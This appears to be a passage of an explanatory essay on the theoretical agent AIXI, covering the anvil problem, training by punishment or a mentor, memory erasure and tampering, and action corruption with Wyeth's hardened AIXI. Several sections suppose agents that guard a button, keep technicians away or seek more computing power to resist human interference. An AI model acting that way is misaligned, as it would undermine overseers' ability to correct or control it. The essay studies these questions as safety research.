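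The size of the punishment also matters. A brief punishment teaches AIXI to expect a brief loss, and it may still suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff. Xia suggests punishments that grow steeply as the agent approaches the edge. Bensinger thinks the agent would have to expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount of 0.9, that is 10 units. An agent that expects punishments of this size may do little except avoid them.

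The semimeasure results raise a problem that is missing from the dialogue, which is two years older. If the trainer gives negative rewards and the agent counts the end of its percepts as zero, the punishments make death more attractive. An agent that expects more punishment than reward could do best by jumping. A trainer who uses AIXI's standard formula should therefore punish by giving smaller positive rewards, although the example above shows that even this can make a risky action look better.

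One advantage of human pain over a trainer with a button is that it comes from the body, so it works even when nobody is watching. A reader of the dialogue argued that pain is imperfect but good enough to keep most people from doing suicidally stupid things, and that an AIXI that destroyed itself would only waste money. Bensinger answered that pain doesn't stop people from texting while driving. Pain evolved over a very long time to fit past dangers, and for new ones people have to reason about death in the abstract. He thought an AI that relied on punishment would need constant supervision, which would limit how far it could outperform its supervisors.

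The injuries of people born unable to feel pain show how much pain helps protect the body. These people can think about themselves as well as anyone, so a self-model doesn't replace pain in early life. But those who survive childhood can learn to protect themselves without pain, by checking for injuries and following rules that others give them.

A robot could have pain sensors that lower its reward whenever part of its body strains or overheats. One commenter who knew the theory well thought that such sensors, together with repairs after early accidents, would improve an AIXI-like robot's chances of learning to protect its body. But the commenter expected the robot to destroy itself eventually if it became capable enough to plan around its pain signals. This seems right, because although built-in sensors deal with the problem of the absent trainer, a clever agent can disconnect them, and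 a sensor that measures only strain won't react to a danger that destroys the robot without straining it.

### A symbol for death

Xia also tries to put death directly into AIXI's hypotheses. One idea is to delete every program in which good rewards continue after the agent sees signs of imminent death. Bensinger asks how anyone could list in advance every pattern of pixels that a camera might show just before the agent dies. Another idea is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it fears going back there if its body fails. Bensinger expects this false belief to lead to others. An agent too frightened to test the belief would also never correct it.

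Xia's neatest proposal is to let the programs, which print percepts in 0s and 1s, also print a 2 to mean death, and to remove every program that prints anything else after a 2. Using programs that halt would have the same effect.

Bensinger replies that the agent would never expect the symbol. It has seen only 0s and 1s, and for every program that fits this history and then prints a 2, there is a shorter one that keeps printing 0s and 1s. Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor might well expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger answers that for an agent that has seen only numbers, the end of the sequence is more like the word "pineapple". He compares the agent to someone who keeps getting burned and cut while making toast. The injuries, however bad, give that person no reason to think that another attempt will end the universe.

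Bensinger's argument works if a program needs a special instruction to predict the end of the agent's percepts, but sometimes the end follows from a rule the program already has. An agent that has lived through many power cuts may have learned that the next observation arrives only when a certain box has power. If an anvil destroys the box for good, a program with this rule will keep simulating the world, waiting for the power to return, and never print another percept. The program therefore predicts death without a special symbol or any extra bits.

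A reader of the dialogue similarly suggested that if AIXI learns that time skips forward whenever a certain voltage fails, it will predict that if it is destroyed, nobody will restore the voltage before the universe ends. Wyeth noted in the same discussion that standard AIXI already considers histories that end, because some programs loop forever without printing. The probability of such an ending eventually approaches zero, but Wyeth saw no reason why it couldn't sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

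This is probably the best answer to the claim that AIXI can never come to expect anything like death, but it works only if the agent has lived through interruptions and its best program treats the anvil as another way of cutting the power. Even then, if the trainers have always repaired the box, the agent may expect them to repair it after the anvil. That mistake would be about the trainers, and an agent with a perfect self-model could make it too.

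The specialists Bensinger consulted were less worried than he was. The one who compared death to an endless "black" said that any learner, human or not, might drop an anvil on itself before learning that this is harmful. Designers could teach AIXI early on with very bad rewards and by deceiving it, as adults do with children, but this might be very hard to keep up over long periods. Another specialist thought the arguments were good philosophy but would matter only once AIXI was far more intelligent than people.

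### Agents that try everything

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), by Lattimore and Hutter, studies two guarantees that an agent will eventually learn to do as well as possible. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent comes to act optimally in every environment of a given class. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent does so on average over time, and may keep exploring, but less and less often. Both guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. As *AIXIjs* notes, every policy therefore counts as optimal once the agent is in a trap, because no policy would do better there.

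Even the weak standard of asymptotic optimality is dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent which is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become unable to bring about its own destruction. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer destroy itself. Weakly asymptotically optimal agents face a slightly milder version of this result. The theorem relies on the "No Heaven" assumption, which is that no course of action leads to nearly perfect rewards forever.

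The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the agent stops trying something, such as jumping off a ledge, after $n$ attempts. There is a computable world that matches the real one exactly, except that attempt $n+1$ brings perfect rewards for ever. That world fits everything the agent has seen, so it stops there too and never gets those rewards, which means it isn't asymptotically optimal. It must therefore keep jumping. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and this falls towards zero as the attempts continue.

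As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

An agent must sometimes act at random to achieve strong asymptotic optimality. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) describes a theoretical agent called Inq that achieves it by exploring at random, more often when it expects to learn more. AIXI doesn't achieve it, and can stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile.

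Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified AIXI that can always take a reward of 0.5. It can also try a second action, which gives nothing at first but may start giving 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to this never happening. With a discount of 0.9 and rewards scaled so that 1 at every step is worth 1, trying the second action at the start is worth about 0.59, which is more than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to "never" rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying.

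This is encouraging for AIXI but doesn't guarantee safety. Whether AIXI considers a cliff worth testing depends on its prior and on what it has seen. The specialist who had compared AIXI's training to raising children thought its lack of an optimality guarantee was a blessing, because AIXI, unlike human teenagers, explores no more than is strictly rational. They also thought that an optimistic variant would be much harder to control, and that a pessimistic one might be easy to control but need a push to do anything.

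### Asking a mentor

Cohen and his coauthors also propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. It has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers falls towards zero. Cohen and his coauthors prove that Mentee does at least as well as the mentor in the long run, assuming that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers possible and that Mentee doesn't plan further and further ahead over time.

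The test of Mentee used a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor had the locations of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and more than Inq and two other curious agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of its steps.

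The mentor makes the exploration safe, but nothing guarantees that the actions Mentee chooses for itself are safe. It may generalise badly from what it has seen and take a fatal action that it expects to be safe. The authors acknowledge that a mentor who could recognise and veto every dangerous action would be better still. But they think that in complicated environments a mentor may avoid some fatal sequences of actions only because they are strange, without recognising that they are fatal. Mentee can benefit from that caution while it is copying the mentor.

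They compare this to raising a child. For years, parents try to keep the child's surroundings close to ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not their neck. By the time the parents stop, the child should know enough to judge which unknown dangers to avoid.

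## Erased and altered memories

After a power cut, the agent can compare the new clock reading with the last one it remembers. Suppose instead that the button in Armstrong's thought experiment wipes the agent's memory. The agent goes back to its prior and may need a thousand steps to rediscover how to make Grues. It makes fewer of them in the meantime, but it has no record of having made more. Armstrong concludes that the agent will never act to protect its memory from erasure, because each erasure also removes the evidence that it did harm.

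Deleting only the agent's most recent memories leaves a misleading trace. Suppose the agent has 100 Grues when the clock reads 50, and adds one per step. When the clock reads 60, someone deletes the last ten steps from its memory. The next observation shows the clock at 61 and 111 Grues, so in the agent's record time jumps forward and eleven Grues appear at once. To the agent, this looks like a power cut during which the Grues multiplied on their own. An agent that counts only the steps it observes would welcome another such gap, but it would struggle to find the cause because the deleted memories include seeing someone press the button.

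Advance warning wouldn't help AIXI either, even from the scanner in Bensinger's dialogue. AIXI's formula computes every future action from the complete history up to that point, including percepts that someone will have erased by then.

Bensinger points out in *The Problem with AIXI* that punishing an agent for tampering with its memory does little good if the tampering makes it forget the punishment. Xia replies that small punishments as the agent gets close to tampering would teach it to stay away. That could work as long as the agent always stops in time, but an erasure that reaches back far enough would also remove its memories of the small punishments.

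Traces outside the agent could survive when its memory is erased. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) describes experiments in which the surroundings of agents that learn from rewards served as a form of external memory, although the agents hadn't set out to create one. A Grue-maker whose memory was wiped might likewise find lids on its boxes and relearn its task faster. But AIXI has no reason to leave itself notes, because its plans assume that it will remember everything.

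Armstrong allows one exception. If the button sometimes garbles the memory instead of erasing it, the agent may survive with a record of the press and of something unpleasant that seemed to go with it. It could then guard the button to avoid bad alterations, which would incidentally protect it from erasure. Its evidence would be biased, because it would remember only the presses that failed to erase its memory. Even if only one press in twenty fails, every press in its record will be a failure. An agent that takes deadly gambles grows too confident because it remembers only the ones it survived. Here the bias makes the agent more careful, but only until the next successful erasure.

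### A Grue that went missing

Altered memories are easier to notice. Suppose the agent has made one Grue per step and recorded the count as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and someone changes the 4 to a 3. The record is now 1, 2, 3, 3, 5. The agent remembers making a Grue at the fourth step, yet the count didn't rise then, and it rose by two at the fifth. The agent knows of no way to make two Grues at once, and its other memories suggest that there were four Grues after the fourth step.

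Unlike a person, AIXI can't suspect that its memory is wrong. It tests each program by whether the program prints exactly the percepts in AIXI's history, and no program can express the claim that the history is wrong. So AIXI discards the correct program, in which every step adds one Grue. The best remaining program will probably be the same one with an exception for step 4, which makes it about ten bits longer. AIXI would then interpret the altered memory as a real event in which a Grue briefly disappeared and came back.

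One exception does little harm to the agent's predictions. But if people keep altering entries, the list of exceptions grows, and eventually a program that predicts them will be shorter than the list, just as a rule about the power button became shorter than a list of clock jumps. The agent might notice that the jumps happen only when a certain technician is in a certain mood, which would give it a reason to keep the technician out of that mood.

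Armstrong accepts that the agent resists bad false memories but seeks out good ones, so it is not protecting the accuracy of its memory. If the technician had changed the 4 to a 5, the agent would believe that a Grue had arrived a step early, and it would try to make this happen more often.

### A cause that comes too late

In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader objected that the agent could never trace the jumps to the button. Suppose someone presses the button at step 100 and this changes the agent's memory of step 10. The agent believes its memory, so it thinks something odd happened at step 10. To blame the button, it would need a hypothesis in which an event at step 100 affects the world 90 steps earlier.

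AIXI has no such hypotheses, because its environments must be chronological. The definition in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) amounts to

$$P_\nu(e_1, \dots, e_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_m) = P_\nu(e_1, \dots, e_t \mid a_1, \dots, a_t) \quad \text{for every } m > t$$

where the left side is the probability that environment $\nu$ gives to the first $t$ percepts if the agent's actions up to step $m$ are $a_1, \dots, a_m$. If two sequences of actions are the same up to step $t$, the percepts up to step $t$ must have the same probabilities, whatever the agent does later. But whether anyone presses the button at step 100 may well depend on what the agent does later. It might hide the button at step 50. A program in which the press altered the percept at step 10 would make that percept depend on the agent's action at step 50, which the definition rules out.

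A program that fixes the whole history of the universe in advance and reveals it step by step wouldn't get around this. It would also have to fix AIXI's own actions, so AIXI couldn't use it to choose between them.

Armstrong replied that the oddity and the press could have a common cause. If people decide before step 10 to press the button at step 100, their plan can cause both, without the press having to affect the past. An agent that models people well might even recognise the plan before they do.

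This reply is correct but covers fewer cases than it seems to. People may alter the memory of step 10 because of something the agent did at step 50. In that case no plan exists before step 10, and by the rule above nothing else before step 10 can substitute for one. Another difficulty did not come up in the discussion. Suppose the agent has learned that when people plan a press, a Grue goes missing some time before the press. At step 195, people plan to press the button at step 210 and change the memory of step 200. The agent may try to talk them out of it before step 200. But at step 200 the memory hasn't been altered yet and all the Grues are present, so the agent concludes that no press is coming and stops resisting. At step 210 someone presses the button, and the record then fits the agent's theory again. The theory therefore makes the agent careful only until step 200, and removes any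 reason to resist during the ten steps before the press, when resistance would still work.

The same reader remarked that Armstrong's argument seemed to need alterations that affect memories from around the time of the press. Some alterations do affect them, as in the table, where someone tampers with the record between the sixth and seventh steps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
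| True count | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Record after changing step 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Record after changing steps 4 to 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

In the last row, the count rises by two right after the press because the false record must eventually give way to accurate observations. An ordinary program can represent this sequence, in which the press comes before the extra Grue, so an agent that dislikes the jump has a reason to guard the button. The objection is therefore strongest against changes to isolated old entries and weaker against rewriting everything up to the present.

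To hide the jump in the last row, the tamperers would also have to remove a real Grue. Armstrong assumes that people can't make a completely credible alteration. If they can, the agent won't notice the alteration or learn from it, even if it harms the agent badly, such as by deleting its knowledge of where the thieves live.

Another reader asked whether AIXI could protect itself inside a box from which it couldn't see any people, but nobody answered. Armstrong had suggested that an agent might learn that the oddities stop during long periods without human contact, and act on that. This requires the agent to perceive when it is in contact with people. An agent in a sealed box may still detect strange jumps in its record, but it can't do anything about them unless they correlate with something else it can perceive and influence.

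### When the environment writes the memory

Armstrong's tamperers change a few entries. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, consider a much more powerful adversary. In their framework, the environment outputs the agent's entire memory at every step. It can add one accurate entry, delete half the record or replace it with a different history, but it cannot change the agent's code.

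They call a memory true if it contains one entry for each step that has really passed and if each version of it begins with the whole of the previous one. Any other memory is counterfeit. Their first theorem is that an agent can sometimes prove its memory is counterfeit by working out what it would have done at each step and finding a recorded action it would never have chosen. AIXI in Armstrong's thought experiment doesn't make this check.

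The check is easy to evade. Suppose the environment behaves normally for ten steps, then deletes the last five from the agent's memory and changes the last remaining observation. That observation came after the last remembered action, so every remembered action is still one the agent would have chosen. The environment can repeat this forever. After 1,000 real steps, the agent will remember about 500, and the environment will have tampered with its memory about 100 times.

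Orseau and Ring next give their agents a trustworthy watch, which would reveal any steps missing from the record. The environment must now supply a record of the right length. They compare three agents, one that seeks accurate predictions, one that seeks reward and one that seeks knowledge. They give arguments about these agents instead of full proofs.

The environment can keep fooling the prediction-seeking agent indefinitely. If this agent only ever sees 0s, or only ever sees 1s, it settles into a routine that an ordinary program can predict. The environment first shows it 0s for long enough that either routine would have set in. It then replaces the agent's memory with a complete false history in which the agent has seen only 1s and taken exactly the actions it would have taken in that case. At the next step the environment restores the history of 0s, and it continues to switch between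 the two. Reward-seeking agents such as AIXI can be fooled in the same way, because in some environments they stop exploring and become just as predictable.

The knowledge-seeking agent does better, and the environment can fool it only finitely often. Suppose a program could always predict the agent's actions. Then two environments could respond identically to the action it takes and differently to one it never takes, and the agent would never find out which environment it was in. This contradicts Orseau's earlier proof that the agent eventually learns such differences, so an environment can't keep filling in the right actions when it forges the agent's history. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the argument doesn't rule out an environment that produces a believable forgery by systematically transforming the agent's real history, without predicting anything.

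A reward-seeking agent might be able to protect its history by encrypting it, but only in environments that let it write to its own memory, and many don't.

These results are about the worst case, and they don't refute Armstrong. They assume an environment that can invent a whole past and keep it consistent with everything the robot will ever see, which takes far more power than editing one number in a robot's memory. But they show that unlimited computing power doesn't by itself enable an agent to recognise a false memory. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau mentions a more ordinary danger, that a robot might lose its memory in a collision.

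### Doubting every memory

AIXI normally never needs to act at random, but memory tampering can also change that. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that resets the agent's memory to the same state after each of the first two steps. From then on, it rewards the agent only for taking a different action from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent with the same memory always takes the same action, so it never gets a reward and its memory never changes. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin gets a reward about half the time.

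Orseau and Ring then try to design an agent that knows its memory may be false. All it has is its present memory, $m$. It doesn't know how many steps have passed or what it did in them. Leaving its actions aside at first, they define the probability of finding itself with that memory as

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,U(q)_t = m} \gamma_t$$

where $q$ is an environment program with prior weight $w_q$, $U(q)_t$ is the memory it produces at step $t$, $\gamma_t$ is a discount that gives later steps less weight, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of all the discounts. In words, each environment gets credit for every step at which it would leave the agent with exactly this memory.

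Adding actions leads to a regress. To choose an action, the agent must simulate its future self, which won't remember the present and so must simulate all its possible pasts. Orseau and Ring avoid the regress by giving equal weight to every sequence of actions the agent could have taken.

The resulting agent can give surprisingly little weight to the possibility that its memory is accurate. Suppose its memory is a string of 100 random bits. One environment records the agent's actions, each of them a 0 or a 1. Another ignores the actions and supplies the same string at every step. The second environment's program has to contain the string, which adds about 100 bits to its length and lowers its weight by a factor of about $2^{100}$. The first program is short, but only one in $2^{100}$ action sequences would have produced the string, which lowers its weight by about the same factor. However,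 the first environment produces the string only at step 100, while the second produces it at every step. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and we ignore the short fixed parts of the programs, the environment that ignores the agent gets several hundred thousand times the weight. Discounting later steps less steeply would narrow the gap, but Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

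They also leave two questions open. An agent that acts at random can do better when something tampers with its memory, but it can't check its record by recomputing what it would have done. If the environment could also change the agent's code, the check would fail even for a deterministic agent, because the code it runs now may not be the code that chose its earlier actions.

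## Interference with the agent's decisions

Interference with an agent's decision rule can change what it does without touching its memory. In another version of Armstrong's thought experiment, the button reverses this rule, so that the agent outputs 0 where it would otherwise have output 1. If the agent has 100 Grues and someone holds the button down for ten steps, it destroys a Grue at every step and ends up with 90 instead of 110. Over the ten steps, it loses a total of 110 units of utility, compared with 60 in the power cut with thieves.

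Yet Armstrong concludes that the agent has no reason to guard this button. In the agent's record, every 1 created a Grue and every 0 destroyed one, both before and after the press. The program that describes its world still fits the whole record, so the button seems to do nothing. The agent also plans as if it will always take the best action, so it expects to reach 110 Grues whether or not someone is about to press the button.

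Armstrong allows for indirect effects. If the technicians take a few Grues home whenever they press the button, the agent will learn to keep the technicians away from the button, but only because they take the Grues.

### Could it notice the switch?

Some readers of Armstrong's post found this hard to believe of such an intelligent agent. One argued that it would surely notice that the number of Grues tends to fall after a press. Armstrong replied that the agent already knows exactly why the number fell, because it knows that it output 0s. It doesn't know why it output them and has no interest in finding out.

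Another reader had a better objection. Someone studying the part of the universe where AIXI runs might best model it as a goal-seeking process that makes or destroys Grues depending on a switch's position. If AIXI came to believe this while it still wanted Grues, it would protect the switch.

AIXI gives a program credit for predicting percepts, not for predicting AIXI's own actions. Suppose one program contains only the rule that 1 creates a Grue and 0 destroys one, and another adds a 40-bit description of the goal-seeking process and its switch. Given the same actions, both programs print the same percepts. The longer program therefore starts with about a trillionth of the shorter one's weight, and that ratio stays the same however often someone presses the button. Unlike the power button, this button causes no clock jumps that the shorter program would have to list.

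Some exotic programs accept AIXI's next action and then hand control to a simulated agent. In some of these, the switch matters because the simulated agent will obey it after the handover. But such a program has to describe both the handover and the switch, so its weight is even smaller. It might lead AIXI to cover the switch if doing so required no sacrifice, but not if it meant losing even one Grue.

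AIXI favours short programs that fit its percepts, and a program can be excellent by that standard while leaving out something the agent badly needs to know. A third reader argued that if AIXI keeps making mistakes that a self-model would have prevented, it isn't selecting the best hypothesis and so isn't really AIXI. This argument confuses the best hypothesis by AIXI's standard with the one most useful to the agent.

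Wyeth has suggested that a good approximation of AIXI might conclude that a certain box contains an approximation of AIXI seeking the same rewards, and defend it as an ally. The same difficulty arises here. AIXI's own actions already account for every Grue, so the ally appears never to have done anything.

### Radiation and the borrowed controller

Interference with an agent's choices can also happen by accident. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example credited to Samuel Alexander, who researches the theory of learning agents. In some rooms, the radiation is strong enough to flip bits in the robot's processor and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

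Wyeth uses the term "action corruption" for cases where the machine carries out a different action from the one its policy would have chosen. People can infer that thinking is physical when surgeons change someone's behaviour by putting electrodes into their brain. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn this about its own thinking from an operation on its processor, and eventually found that they had been using slightly different definitions of AIXI.

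The usual definition of AIXI picks the policy with the highest expected reward from the start. This determines what AIXI does after any history it could have produced, but not after an off-policy history, which contains actions it would never have chosen. Off-policy histories don't occur in the standard theory, because nothing there interferes with AIXI's policy.

One way to fill the gap is to have AIXI take its recorded actions as given, update its beliefs on what followed them, and choose the best action from there. This version might be called trusting AIXI. Wyeth compares it to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. AIXI likewise learns from past mistakes what its actions do, but has no reason to expect more mistakes once it is choosing the actions.

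The alternative is for AIXI to ignore the recorded actions and work out what it would have done. It starts with its first choice, which it made before it had perceived anything. It combines that choice with the first percept to work out its second choice, and continues to the present:

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is AIXI's ordinary policy, $e_i$ is the percept at step $i$, and $a^*_t$ is the recomputed choice at step $t$. The agent then acts as if its history consisted of these choices and the percepts it remembers. Wyeth calls this agent hardened AIXI, after the radiation hardening of electronics.

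This works only if the policy is deterministic, so the agent needs a fixed rule for breaking ties. The agent also has to recompute all its earlier choices at every step, so step 1,000 takes roughly a thousand times as long as step 1. In principle, though, hardened AIXI is no harder to approximate than AIXI, because the approximated choices settle in order, from earliest to latest.

Recomputing past actions is not a new idea. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, notes in a footnote that a deterministic agent needs no record of its actions because it can recompute them. Orseau and Ring's agents recompute theirs to detect a false memory. Hardened AIXI uses the recomputed actions in place of the recorded ones, without inferring that its memory is false.

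### The hot room

Suppose a robot can enter a radioactive room and pull one of two levers. The correct lever gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives −1. The robot can identify the correct lever, but there is a 40% chance that radiation will flip its choice. If it stays outside, it gets a reward of 0.5.

After ten visits, a typical record contains six pulls of the correct lever, each followed by a reward of 1, and four pulls of the wrong lever, each followed by −1. Trusting AIXI's theory of the levers fits this record perfectly, so it plans to pull the correct lever next time, expects a reward of 1, and goes in again.

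Hardened AIXI works out that it chose the correct lever all ten times. In its version of the history, that lever gave a reward of 1 six times and −1 four times. This rules out its old theory, and the best replacement will probably be that the correct lever fails about 40% of the time in this room. The expected reward for going in is then $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.2$, so the agent stays outside.

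The table gives the average reward per step once each agent has learned what it can.

| Chance of a flip | Trusting AIXI | Hardened AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5, by staying outside |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.8, by choosing the wrong lever |

In the bottom row, hardened AIXI takes advantage of the radiation by choosing the wrong lever. Nine choices in ten are reversed, so it usually pulls the correct one. Wyeth points out that self-reflective AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions, doesn't compensate in this way. Hardened AIXI prefers to stay outside only when the chance of a reversal is between 25% and 75%.

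Trusting AIXI goes wrong because its record contains the lever the robot actually pulled. If the radiation instead disturbed the motor after the processor had stored its choice, the record would contain ten choices of the correct lever, and trusting AIXI would stay outside too. An agent can therefore easily learn about a jammed arm but may be unable to learn about a flipped bit in its processor.

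Hardened AIXI also treats Armstrong's button differently from his original agent. The button swaps 1 and 0, so after losing a few Grues the agent will learn that choosing 0 creates them while the button is down. From then on the button does no harm, and the agent again has no reason to guard it. If the button made the output random, no choice could compensate for it. An agent with 100 Grues would still have 100 on average throughout the ten steps, and would get 55 fewer units of utility than it could have. It would therefore want to keep people away from the button.

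### The theorem

Wyeth proved that this works for any pattern of corruption that a program can describe. The proof uses a corruption function

$$f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}a_t, e_{<t})$$

which gives the probability that the machine carries out $a'_t$ when the policy has chosen $a_t$. The subscript $<t$ means everything before step $t$, so the probability can depend on what the machine has already done and perceived. In the hot room, $f$ gives the wrong lever a probability of 0.4 when the policy has chosen the correct one.

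Applying $f$ to a policy $\pi$ gives the corrupted policy that an onlooker would see:

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t \mid a'e_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t}a_t, e_{<t})\,\pi(a_t \mid a'e_{<t})$$

Alternatively, one can leave the policy alone and count the corruption as part of the world. Let $\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ be the probability that the environment returns the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the machine carries out the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The extended environment is

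$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}a_i, e_{<i})$$

The environment receives the agent's choices, corrupts them, and then responds as $\mu$ would. In the extended hot room, even the correct lever gives a reward of −1 with probability 0.4.

The theorem says that for every series of percepts,

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{hard}}}(a'e_{1:t}) = \mu_f^{\pi}\big(a^*(e)e_{1:t}\big)$$

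where $\pi$ is ordinary AIXI, $\pi_{\text{hard}}$ is hardened AIXI, and a policy written above an environment means that the two are interacting. The left side is the probability that hardened AIXI gets these percepts in the original environment while $f$ corrupts its actions. The right side is the probability that ordinary AIXI gets them in the extended environment, where nothing interferes with its policy. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two agents also earn the same on average.

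The proof uses the fact that Hardened AIXI's choices depend only on its percepts, so each series of percepts determines exactly one series of choices. The sum over possible choices in the corrupted policy therefore has only one term, and summing over the actions carried out gives the definition of $\mu_f$. The same argument proves the theorem for any deterministic policy.

Wyeth describes the extended environment with another video game analogy. This time you are playing, and a friend in another room sometimes hacks in and changes your button presses. To you, this is just a strange rule of the game, and AIXI can likewise learn such interference as a rule of its environment.

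Wyeth interprets hardened AIXI as dealing optimally with computable action corruption. That seems fair if "optimally" means as well as AIXI deals with anything else. Hardened AIXI also inherits AIXI's weaknesses. For example, it can't learn to guard against flipped bits if the first one destroys the robot.

Although the record of what the machine did is thrown away, the agent can get the same information through its percepts. If the robot has a camera pointed at the levers, it can see which one its arm pulls. It then learns that radiation makes its arm pull the wrong lever, which is more useful than knowing only that the room gives low reward. Wyeth proves a corollary for the case where the agent can tell from its percepts exactly what its machine did.

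People may be more like hardened AIXI than like trusting AIXI. They hear themselves speak and see their hands move, but it is unclear what other record of their actions they have. Even a conscious decision may not be such a record, since experimenters can sometimes predict a decision before the person is aware of having made it. Wyeth suggests that people may remember only what they heard and saw themselves do, and reconstruct their choices later, but admits that the argument is far from rigorous.

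### From harmless tampering to the anvil

Wyeth uses hardened AIXI to answer the anvil problem. Before the machine has any powerful limbs, engineers teach it about the outside world and tamper with its processor in ways that do no lasting damage. Each time they tamper, the agent sees its body do something other than what it chose. These failures follow the laws of physics, so once the agent knows some physics, it can explain them all with a short addition to that knowledge. For example, it might add that its choices don't get through when the voltages in a certain chip are abnormal.

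An anvil falling on the chip would make those voltages permanently abnormal. The agent can therefore infer that its choices would never take effect again and that it might receive zero reward forever, so it will strongly prefer to avoid this.

This also helps protect the processor components that trusting AIXI might cut out because they seem only to draw power. When engineers disturb one of these components, hardened AIXI sees its choices go wrong. It will then leave the component alone, though it will still wrongly think that the component lets its choices through rather than producing them.

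Wyeth expects the agent to conclude that it has free will "exactly when it has free will," meaning that its choices take effect except when something disturbs the chip. The agent might instead decide that physics determines everything its body does and that its choices make no difference, since the processor obeys physical law whether or not anyone tampers with it. But when nobody is tampering, the recomputed choices match what the body does every time, and no model of the processor in AIXI's hypothesis class is likely to do as well. If such a model predicts each choice with 99% accuracy, then after 1,000 choices the odds will have shifted by a factor of more than 20,000 towards the hypothesis that the agent is in control. That hypothesis fails during tampering, so the agent should learn to treat tampering as an exception.

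### What the argument needs

Engineers have to tamper with the agent's choices before any real damage occurs. An agent that has never seen its choices fail has no reason to think that one particular chip is special, and if its first experience of action corruption is an anvil destroying that chip, it learns nothing. The tampering must also be varied enough for the agent to find the general rule. Training by pain has the same limitation.

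The recomputation works only if the agent's memory of its percepts is intact. If someone changes the fourth percept in that memory, hardened AIXI will recompute its fifth choice from a false history, and the error may affect every later choice. It could conclude that its actions went wrong for years when nothing had interfered with them. Trusting AIXI would still have a correct record of what it did, so hardening an agent against tampering with its actions can make tampering with its percepts more harmful.

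The agent must also recompute its choices correctly. This is the most demanding condition, because the recomputation runs on the same processor that the radiation hits. A passing fault does little harm, since the robot can leave the hot room and then work out correctly what it meant to do there. Leaving the room does not fix permanent damage. If Armstrong's button also reverses the recomputation and stays down, the altered machine will calculate what a Grue-destroyer would have done all its life, compare this with years of rising Grue numbers, and may reach absurd conclusions about what its outputs do. The theorem excludes this case by definition, since $f$ changes only the policy's output, not the policy itself.

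Finally, the machine must be a very good approximation of AIXI. A real machine can only estimate AIXI's best action, and the estimate improves with more computing power. Suppose engineers upgrade the processor, and the new version disagrees with 15 of the machine's last 100 choices. Nothing interfered with those choices, but 15 of them look wrong to the upgraded agent. It may then attribute the results of its old choices to the ones it would make now.

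The agent may also notice that its choices seem to go wrong less often after each upgrade, and conclude that more computing power protects it from corruption. Wyeth suggested that this might lead such an agent to seek more computing power, but couldn't prove it, because the approximations may not converge in an orderly way. One commenter thought that even an agent with a rough model of itself would find the effects of upgrades much harder to predict than the effects of damage. It could tell that losing half its processor would be bad, but not what it would do if it were ten times smarter and then improved itself again. Wyeth agreed this was a good point and left the question open.

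### Is hardened AIXI looking at itself?

Hardened AIXI repeatedly works out what it would have done, which seems to be a form of self-knowledge, so it may not count as an agent without a self-model.

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar device called a reality check. Before acting, the agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If so, it acts normally; if not, it decides that the situation can't be real and repeats one fixed action from then on. The paper calls the underlying thought ("in reality I would have done something else") a self-reflective observation.

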